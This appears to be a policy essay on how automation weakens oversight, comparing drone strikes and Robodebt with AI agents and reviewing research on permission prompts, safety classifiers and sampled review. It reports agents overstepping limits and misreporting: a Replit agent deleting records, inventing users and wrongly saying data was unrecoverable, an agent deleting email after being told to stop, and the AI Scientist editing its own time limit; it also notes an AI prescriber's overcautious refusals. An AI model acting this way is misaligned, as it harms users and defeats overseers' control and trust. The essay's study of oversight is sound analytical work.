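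An overseer who examines a programme because her own side is losing something by it may not notice the harm to outsiders, although people who worry about cheap automated action tend to assume she will. Dutch legislators and Michigan's earlier auditors looked for money that the government was losing, and their findings gave officials a reason to treat claimants more harshly. More scrutiny of this kind would probably have made things worse for claimants.

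### One rule for everyone

Automation did make it easier to correct the errors afterwards. Because the Australian government had used the same rule on everyone, a declaration that Amato's debt was unlawful implied that hundreds of thousands of others were too. The government's records showed whose income it had averaged and how much each person had repaid, so it could refund people who had never complained. Michigan was also able to review more than 62,000 cases.

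If investigators had made hundreds of thousands of separate misjudgements, each victim would have had to find out what had gone wrong in their own file. A class action would have been much harder because the members would have had less in common. The Dutch compensation scheme, in which officials had to assess many parents' losses individually, gives some idea of the difficulty. Families waited years for a decision.

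However, investigators would probably have made fewer mistakes, because they had reviewed only about 20,000 cases a year and had obtained evidence before raising a debt. A shared error makes compensation easier mainly because it has harmed so many people in the same way. Compensation is also slow, and under the 2026 settlement the last individually assessed payments should be made by July 2028, 13 years after the first debts.

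The victims also needed evidence beyond computer records, which showed who had paid but not what officials had known about the law. That information was in emails, briefings and legal opinions, many of which came out only through the royal commission. The first settlement, made without those documents, was worth about $112 million, and the second added more than four times as much compensation.

Robodebt's uniform rule could still have helped overseers find the flaw much earlier. An auditor could have taken a few hundred of the 433,000 debts at random, obtained the payslips and compared the real fortnightly earnings with the averages. This would have taken weeks rather than years, and the department's own comparison in 2014 suggests the problem would have been obvious.

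## What carries over to AI agents

AI agents share only some of the features that made drone strikes and automated debts easy to neglect, so the fifth premise is only partly true. An agent removes most of the labour from an action, as Robodebt did, but its mistakes often hurt the person using it, who then has a strong reason to complain.

### The costs that disappear

Suppose a firm has 50,000 old customer records and wants to delete the ones it no longer needs. If employees do the work, a manager has to find people and may have to ask for money to hire more. The employees get tired and complain, and one of them may object that some customers still rely on their records. Each employee can review only a few hundred records a day, so a supervisor can check a fair share of their decisions.

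When an agent does the work, no tired employees complain and no colleague objects, so the manager loses that warning. The manager also doesn't need more staff, so nobody senior has to approve a request for them. The work has no natural limit either, and the agent may finish all 50,000 records overnight, before the supervisor has looked at one.

Agents do sometimes stop and ask. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied millions of interactions with its models, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. It reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping (35 per cent) was to offer the user a choice between ways of doing the task, whereas a colleague might have objected to the task itself. Only 11 per cent of stops were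 to get approval before acting.

People are also giving agents more to do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's median uninterrupted stretch of work is about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn.

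### The costs that remain

Running an agent still costs money. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 9 per cent said that costs and usage limits did not affect how they used the agents, and 39 per cent often hit a usage limit before finishing a task. So a bill or a limit can make someone stop and check what the agent is doing. But the bill depends on how much computing the agent uses, which has little to do with how much harm it does. An agent can cost much more to run when it writes a harmless report than when it deletes a database.

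Agents can also damage their users' own systems. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who was building a product with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives, added 4,000 invented users and told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. At Amazon, a coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. A researcher at Meta asked an agent to sort her email, and it kept deleting messages while she repeatedly told it to stop. In all three cases, the users knew something was wrong without a newspaper or legislator telling them.

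If an agent harms somebody else, a court may make its user, the user's employer or the agent's maker pay. Liability would make those behind the agent bear a cost for harming outsiders, and the argument about oversight is that this cost is missing. Who should be liable is still an open question, and one that Kolt (2026) tries to answer in *Governing AI Agents*. The victim also has to find out who was responsible, and Huang reports that only 28 per cent of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person who is accountable for it.

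### How people answer permission prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These prompts restore a little of the effort that automation removed, because the user has to stop and decide. The user can block the action, but approving it takes very little effort.

Claude Code users approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. These figures don't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 in 100 were safe.

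Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks each action and allows or blocks it, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

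Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not have harmed them. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people protect their own files, but a much better one to how they review actions when they have nothing to lose, which is the situation that worries critics of low-risk action.

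People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60 per cent of these.

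The plain-language prompts and short sessions must have helped. More than a third of the requests were overreach, so paying attention was often worthwhile, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. But Yan's figure may understate how carefully people read, because some may have been happy for the agent to phone the airport even though nobody had asked it to.

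Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could allow each kind, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the overreach the agent asked about. The group without rules approved 40 per cent.

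People in the group with rules answered about 11 prompts each instead of 18, so having too many prompts cannot explain the difference. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules, but the result counts against the hope that people will read prompts carefully if there are fewer.

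### What makes a user look

People say they pay more attention when more is at stake. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 77 per cent said they were more careful with an agent's requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. But 34 per cent had become less careful over time, and 21 per cent approved requests by default. One interviewee said that reading every prompt "defeats the point of being faster".

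That comment suggests that the user may have stopped reading the prompts because reading takes time and rarely reveals a problem, rather than because the agent's actions are cheap, as the argument about cost assumes. The two explanations are connected, since cheap actions are why there are so many prompts. Still, a user may know that an action could do harm and approve it unread.

The survey by Wu and colleagues supports this. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Seventy per cent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. Heavy users may hear about more problems and approve more actions, but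 most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Sixty-five of the developers worked on systems whose failure could injure people or cause other serious harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than the other developers did. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people who build such systems may have other safeguards.

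Experience changes how people oversee agents. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work an agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

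Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, though experienced users may simply take on harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason Anthropic found for stepping in was to supply technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

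Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out individual actions. They clearly scrutinise agents when they care about the outcome. A plan determines whether users will get what they want, while a single command usually makes little visible difference to them. But a plan that suits the user can still harm somebody else.

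### Reviewing the finished work

Programmers often submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which other people can read and discuss before accepting it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub. They found that 61 per cent had no recorded review and that AI alone had reviewed most of the rest.

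In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the two kinds of request got similar scrutiny. 71 per cent of the AI-written requests got a review, compared with 65 per cent of the human-written ones. At least one person took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the AI-written requests and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. The headline figure of 61 per cent looks like a collapse in scrutiny, but it probably reflects which projects use agents more than how people treat agents' work.

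The comments in those reviews did differ. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2 per cent on human-written ones. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix a failing test is still supervising it, but may not have judged whether the change is a good idea.

Other studies give mixed evidence. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of accepted pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment, and that projects accepted them faster than human-only ones. These changes may have been simpler. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that projects accept AI-written pull requests less often than human ones, so people evidently don't accept everything.

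The volume of code is a clearer problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. The extra work also falls on people who did not ask for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code, describes how agents make a change easy to produce, while the project's maintainers still have to work out whether it is safe to accept.

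Here automation has moved a burden from the user to outsiders who can refuse it. Reviewers told Rahman and colleagues that they would put off or reject AI-written changes that arrived without an explanation, proper testing or a person who would answer for them. Projects have also begun to write rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects had a policy on AI, and about three-quarters of those policies required human involvement. The maintainers noticed the burden quickly because it fell on them, and they could act because they controlled what went into the project. A person who loses a benefit or is turned down for a job because of an agent's mistake does not notice the problem as quickly and has no control over the decision.

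Even a willing reviewer may not be able to tell that an agent has made a mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the range that the test accepted.

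The laboratory's team found the mistake only by going back over how the agent had reached its answer, which is slow work. Passi and Singh describe another test, in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, which is probably longer than finding the answer without any agents.

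### One reviewer and 20,000 actions

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week to check every action. She can spend 12 minutes on each if employees take 200 actions a week, but only about 7 seconds if agents take 20,000.

She could instead read a random 1 per cent of the agents' actions and keep her 12 minutes. Twenty of the week's actions are harmful, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that she misses all of them is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 per cent.

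She would read the same number of actions each week, with the same care, and find a harmful one about as often as before. She couldn't tell from this work that harmful actions had risen from one every five weeks to 20 a week.

Now suppose a program monitors every action and flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 18 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so she has about 218 to read at 11 minutes each.

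| Method | Actions she reads | Time for each | Harmful actions among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 200 actions by employees | 200 | 12 minutes | 0.2 |
| Read all 20,000 actions by agents | 20,000 | 7 seconds | 20 |
| Read a random 1 per cent | 200 | 12 minutes | 0.2 |
| Read what the monitor flags | 218 | 11 minutes | 18 |

The example assumes that, given enough time, she recognises every harmful action, and that she sees it early enough to prevent or undo the harm. It also assumes that she can judge each action on its own, and that the monitor detects every kind of harm equally well.

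Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw, so real reviewers may fall well short of this. But about one in 12 flagged actions is harmful, and a reviewer who knows that will probably stay more alert than someone whose prompts are nearly all safe. Most of the harm may also be reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its service for software developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions it sampled.

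Judging actions one at a time is a more serious weakness. Huang points out that a user can approve 47 reasonable steps without seeing where they lead. The agent that used one fly's data to represent the whole group would probably have passed this kind of review too, since reading one fly's data is reasonable in itself.

The monitor's error rates are fairly realistic. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and 52 actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of the dangerous ones. With those rates, the reviewer would have about 97 flagged actions to read, with 25 minutes for each, and three or four harmful ones would get through instead of two. But the 17 per cent is based on only nine missed actions, so the true miss rate could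 be quite different.

Even with a monitor, the reviewer also runs short of time if the number of actions grows enough. If agents take 200,000 actions a week, the monitor in the example flags about 2,180, which leaves the reviewer little more than a minute for each.

Somebody also has to decide what the monitor looks for. Anthropic's classifier comes with more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and interfering with shared systems. These rules mostly protect the user and the user's organisation. If a government department told an agent to calculate debts by averaging people's pay, the agent would probably break none of them, because it would be doing what its user wanted.

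### Where the comparison fails

A coding agent's mistakes usually damage its user's own code, which alerts the user that something is wrong. Drone strikes removed this kind of warning, because a missile that hits the wrong house does no damage to the country that fired it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured, and it is unusually easy to oversee because people can test a program before they release it. Anthropic warns that this may not be true in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Mistakes in those fields are also more likely to harm a client, patient or borrower than to harm the person using the agent.

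Agents can also keep more complete records than auditors could usually get from human staff. An agent can log every command it runs with almost no effort, whereas a caseworker may leave no trace of why she made a decision. But a log is useful only if someone can make sense of it, and only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

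Software can read those logs, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Anthropic's classifier caught the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted, and Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for it. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier and 6.3 per cent of those in which a person approved each action. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose to approve actions by hand may do different work, but it supports the same conclusion.

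The fifth premise holds only if the cost of acting falls faster than the cost of checking. That no longer seems true for dangerous commands, since a program can check every one at very little cost. It is still true of work that somebody has to understand to judge, such as the fruit fly analysis or a large code change. It may be most true of harm to outsiders, because the people who pay for the checking have the least reason to look for that harm.

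### Users, firms and legislatures

An AI agent's user is its closest overseer and often the first person it harms. Users are therefore good at noticing a deleted file or a misunderstood request, but much worse at noticing that the agent has copied someone else's private data or sent strangers a misleading message. They can also quickly lose interest in individual actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

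AI firms see more than their users do, because they pay the computing bills, suffer the outages and can compare what thousands of agents have done. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents misbehaved, and says its classifier once stopped an agent from deleting AI training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The risk of such losses gives a firm a strong reason to watch at least its own systems closely.

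But firms also want more work done. Anthropic says that business customers who use the classifier instead of prompts submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, which is a selling point as well as a safety finding. According to Huang, a few weeks before Amazon's coding tool caused the outage, the company had told its engineers to use the tool for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work. Managers who count output this way resemble those who judged Robodebt by the number of reviews. A firm can also put an employee in charge of an agent without giving her the time, training or authority to supervise it. Passi and Singh warn that such employees become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

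Researchers have studied how developers, reviewers and consumers oversee AI agents, but not whether legislators ask fewer questions about an action when an agent carries it out. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling people who act for others, may not work well on agents that act very fast, on a huge scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. This argument is about what the law could achieve, so it isn't evidence of what legislators notice.

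Huang notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify whether people should oversee individual steps or final outcomes. A company might therefore present its permission prompts as oversight, even though users approve almost all of them.

If the analogy with drone strikes and Robodebt holds, legislators will probably hear quickly about AI agents that cause outages or lose their users' money, because the victims are voters and businesses that know how to complain. Legislators are less likely to hear about small losses spread over many people who never learn that an agent was involved.

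A government department that uses agents may also need to request less funding. Michigan paid $47 million for its fraud system, and a purchase of that size gives legislators a chance to ask what it is for. A department that already subscribes to a general-purpose agent could use it to process benefit claims without requesting more money.

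## What can make overseers look when nothing costs them

Risk or expense can alert overseers to an action, force the actor to ask permission first, or keep the number of actions small enough to review. Laws and procedures can do the same without putting anybody in danger. Governments have tried many such measures, which often fail because the people being overseen control the information or definitions the measures depend on.

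### Counting civilian deaths

Section 3 of Executive Order 13732, which President Obama signed in July 2016, required the director of national intelligence to publish an annual count of American strikes on terrorist targets outside war zones, with estimates of how many combatants and noncombatants had died. The count covered the CIA as well as the military. Officials also had to give general reasons why their figures differed from those of outside groups. Congress had no formal process for making that comparison.

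An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. The Trump administration did not publish the report due in May 2018, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the third section, which required it. The White House called the requirement superfluous. Congress had by then passed its own reporting law, section 1057 of the defence authorization act for 2018, which makes the Pentagon report each year on civilian casualties from US military operations but does not cover the CIA.

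The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in three air strikes on Yemen that April. The Pentagon counted two killed and two injured in all of 2024, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A legislator who waited for American casualties would not have learned about any of these people. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, responded within days. His office's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* describes the Yemen strikes as the deadliest American-caused civilian casualty incidents in decades until a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

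So the duty to report did produce some scrutiny, but the Pentagon decides who counts as a civilian. It found no civilian casualties from the boat strikes, which killed more than 120 people in 2025 according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). Its figures leave out civilians who have "forfeited the protections of civilian status by engaging in hostilities". If it left out the people on the boats for that reason, the government is treating them as having taken part in hostilities, even though it argues, when calculating the 60-day deadline, that the strikes are not hostilities.

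The figures also depend on having people to investigate. An official told The Intercept that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Fifteen incidents in Yemen were still open in February 2026. For the three strikes it confirmed, the military interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, because the area was contested. The Yemen Data Project, an outside group, counted at least 238 civilian deaths in the same campaign.

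The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had stopped funding its civilian-harm database and holding steering committee meetings on civilian harm (The Intercept, 2026). According to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, the inspector general concluded that the department was violating federal law as well as its own policy. The annual report nevertheless praises the military's "strong record of compliance with the law of war", which Human Rights Watch (2026) called part of a facade. Ministers used the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt in a similar way, so a weak report can be worse than no report.

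The reporting seems to have become routine. The Pentagon estimates that the report cost about $2,450 to prepare. Its table lists 68 dead and 47 injured for one of the Yemen strikes, but the text below swaps the two numbers. The report's totals match the table.

Outside groups can still get a case reopened by submitting evidence. Africa Command reopened its file on a 2018 air strike near El Burr in Somalia after civil society organisations sent it information. It had already admitted killing a woman and a child, and it now accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. That admission took seven years, but the file would probably have stayed closed if nobody had been able to submit evidence.

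A better law would assign the counting to someone other than the command that carried out the strike, cover every agency that kills people, and require outside estimates to be printed next to the official ones. It would also attach a consequence to missing or incomplete reports, as Congress did when it withheld a quarter of Pete Hegseth's travel budget over the boat-strike videos.

### Telling people that a computer decided

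The people who receive automated decisions are usually best placed to report problems with them, if they know how the decision was made and where to complain. The Robodebt royal commission recommended that Australian departments disclose when they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, and let independent experts examine the rules. It also called for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman.

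Australia has done some of this. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals tribunal in October 2024, and it can send important cases to a panel whose decisions guide its other members. If such a panel had ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt, the department would have found it much harder to obey the ruling in one case and keep using averaging in the rest. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal departments, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computers to make.

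A privacy policy is a weak way to alert people. A journalist or a charity may learn from it that a department uses automation, but a particular woman won't learn that her debt was calculated from an average. She needs that information, and the calculation, in the letter demanding the money.

The United Kingdom has made automated decisions easier to introduce. Its data protection law used to bar organisations from making significant decisions about people solely by computer, unless the person consented, a contract required it or another law allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed most of that bar but kept restrictions on the use of sensitive data, such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result.

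In effect, Parliament replaced a check before automated decisions are made with one that people must trigger afterwards. This could be reasonable for decisions that people notice and can easily challenge, such as a refused loan. It is riskier for decisions about people who are confused, frightened or hard to reach, like the tens of thousands in Michigan who never appealed against their fraud penalties. The safeguards also apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation that pays somebody to click "approve" has an incentive to call that involvement meaningful.

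Appeals also correct only one case at a time. A law could make successful appeals trigger a wider check. For example, once 20 people had won on the same ground, the department would have to stop using the rule until an outside lawyer had reviewed it. A department could still avoid the trigger by settling each case before a ruling, as the Australian government tried to do, so settlements would have to count too.

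### Asking permission because of the harm

Under the executive branch's reading of the War Powers Resolution, a president needs Congress's permission only when Americans are in danger. The obvious reform is to make the requirement depend on what the operation does to other people. Just Security points to the bipartisan National Security Powers Act, which senators first introduced in 2021. It would define hostilities to include lethal force by the American military, even when used remotely or intermittently. It would also shorten the deadline for approval from 60 days to 20, automatically cut off money for operations that continue without approval, and make new authorizations expire after two years. Under those rules, Trump would have needed a vote on the boat strikes within weeks of the first one.

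The word "intermittently" deals with a trick that presidents of both parties have used, which Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) calls "salami-slicing". During at least ten months of fighting with Iran in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each clash to Congress as a separate event, sometimes adding that it considered the matter closed. Each report started a new 60-day clock, and none ran out. In 2014, Obama sent near-weekly reports about strikes on the Islamic State before deciding that the 2001 AUMF covered them. Biden did much the same with strikes on Iranian-backed militias from October 2023.

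A funding cut-off is harder to argue away than a deadline, because officials who spend money Congress has forbidden them to spend can lose their jobs or face prosecution. Congress used one to end the bombing of Cambodia in August 1973, and another to require most American troops to leave Somalia by the end of March 1994. In both cases Americans had already died in the wider conflict, so neither cut-off shows that Congress would stop an operation that put no Americans at risk. An automatic cut-off is attractive because it would take effect even if nothing had prompted Congress to act.

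Congress can also refuse to approve extra money for a war. Approval generally takes 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it, and 47 had voted to end the Iran war by the spring of 2026. But a small drone campaign may never need extra money. To stop one, Congress has to forbid spending on it from the ordinary budget, and the president can veto that.

Expiry dates force a decision too. The 2001 AUMF had none, and presidents were still relying on it more than twenty years later. Congress did set a limit in October 1983, when it authorised US marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months. Less than two weeks later a bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut, and Reagan withdrew the marines long before the deadline, so the limit was never really tested.

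Surveillance law offers a better test, because surveillance puts hardly any officials in danger. The provision that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk expired on 1 June 2015. Congress had renewed it before, but Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed the programme two years earlier, and this time Congress ended the bulk collection as a condition of renewing the rest. An expiry date can make legislators vote, but they may renew out of habit if they have learned nothing new since the last vote.

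Presidents can set their own limits on strikes. Obama's 2013 guidance allowed strikes outside war zones only if officials were nearly certain that no civilians would be hurt, a test that applied whether or not American pilots were at risk. Trump relaxed the rules in 2017, Biden tightened them in 2022, and Trump relaxed them again in 2025, all without needing Congress's approval.

For AI agents, the equivalent is to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or affects many people. Of the actions Anthropic sampled, 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would ask its user for approval about eight times. Yan's experiment suggests that people won't necessarily read requests just because there are fewer of them, but eight requests leave time for a proper explanation with each.

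In a related proposal, Passi and Singh suggest adding friction at the points where a small error could become a serious one. They argue that intervention works only if users know what the system can do, can see what it has done, and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. They add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people get complacent.

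Irreversibility is also a poor test for some harms. A department can cancel any single debt notice, so a rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions would let an agent send out 400,000 of them without approval. The rule therefore has to take into account how many people an action or policy will reach. When the harm falls on outsiders, the user who wants the job done is the wrong person to approve it.

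### Keeping the numbers down

When Congress funded a campaign against drug trafficking in Colombia in 2000, it allowed no more than 500 American troops and 300 American contractors in the country. The administration later had to return to Congress to raise those limits, so they also gave Congress a say in whether the deployment grew. But the cap applied only to Americans, so companies could hire foreigners without breaching it. A cap on people would also do very little to limit aircraft that have no crew, so a cap on a drone campaign would have to limit the number of strikes.

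It is easy to limit an AI agent's spending, actions or running time, but the limit has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe an example from testing of the AI Scientist, a research system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

If the number of actions can't be capped, overseers can examine a random sample, which can reveal harm that nobody has noticed or complained about. From 2003 Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to see how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that an audit reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent. Most of the effect came from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election,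 so audits may also help protect people who can't vote. However, these auditors were looking for missing public money. Auditors of benefit decisions could do harm if they looked only for overpayments, as the Michigan and Dutch cases suggest.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has combined several of these ideas to supervise AI systems that prescribe medicine. Its Office of AI Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to a year to find out whether the rule is still needed. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using an app to prescribe acne treatments to adults there. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces. The app can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments, and must refer severe cases to a person.

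ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages of review. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app prescribes on its own and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also gives a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly one.

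The app can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with it at least 95 per cent of the time, there are no serious adverse events, and the state approves the move in writing. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively. If a serious event happens later, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. People who supervise AI agents also tend to check less as they gain experience, but Utah allows less checking only when the evidence supports it, and the reduction can be reversed.

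The early stages will provide little evidence. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients. The app could also meet the 95 per cent target by luck. If physicians would accept 92 per cent of its prescriptions in the long run, it would still have about an 18 per cent chance of getting at least 95 out of 100 accepted.

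That makes the last stage more important than it looks, and setting its sample size as a percentage is a good choice. Suppose the app grows to 10,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is harmful. A fixed sample of 100 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one harmful prescription in any month, while a 10 per cent sample would have about a 63 per cent chance. A percentage also means that the company must pay for more of a physician's time when it prescribes more, which restores a little of the cost that automation removed.

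Utah has a longer record with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. After seven months the pilot was still in its first stage, with a physician reviewing every renewal.

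The 91 per cent figure may make the system look worse than it is. When the first physician wanted more information, a second usually thought the renewal was fine. Reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to slides from the State of Utah. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since ordered an independent evaluation.

It also changed the rule for moving to the second stage. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. This stops the company from qualifying on common, easy renewals and then automating the rest. The Utah Department of Commerce set tougher targets for a second refill company, Legion Health, requiring agreement above 98 per cent on its first 250 requests and above 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

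The most serious criticism came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), made up of doctors who license other doctors. In April it complained that it had learned about the Doctronic pilot only after it went live, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and kept the pilot going. But it also set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped plan the acne pilot. The office has a duty to encourage innovation as well as to protect the public, so it helps to have a second overseer that has no duty to encourage innovation and can complain in public.

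Supporters of the pilots point out that delay also harms patients. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that people not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 per cent of the problem. He has a product to sell, but the point about delay is fair. The AI declined to renew in 28 per cent of cases, and physicians thought about three in ten of those decisions were too cautious. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the director of the state office on the shortage of health workers and the long waits. An overseer can miss the people who wait as easily as the people harmed by a bad prescription.

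Whether to review an action before or after it happens should therefore depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Acne cream is well suited to later review, since patients can stop using it. A demand for an old debt can wait a month while somebody checks it, because the delay costs the government very little. A strike that kills someone can't be undone, so only a real emergency justifies reviewing it afterwards.

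Utah picked an easy case because acne patients chose the app, can see whether their skin is improving and can message a physician for free. KSL reports that the company's monthly reports to the state include the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. The same arrangement would be much weaker for a system whose subjects never signed up and did not know it existed.

### Making harm expensive again

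Liability makes harm to others costly for those who cause it. In Utah, each AI prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name. Before enrolling anyone, the company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own money. It may not broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm in its terms of service.

Liability works better when more victims can claim. Someone who causes harm expects to pay the amount of the harm multiplied by the chance that the victim finds out, proves the case and wins full compensation. If an agent's mistake costs a stranger $100 and only one in 50 such victims recovers the money, the firm using the agent expects to pay $2 per mistake. A firm that cared only about money would not pay $5 for a check that was certain to prevent the mistake.

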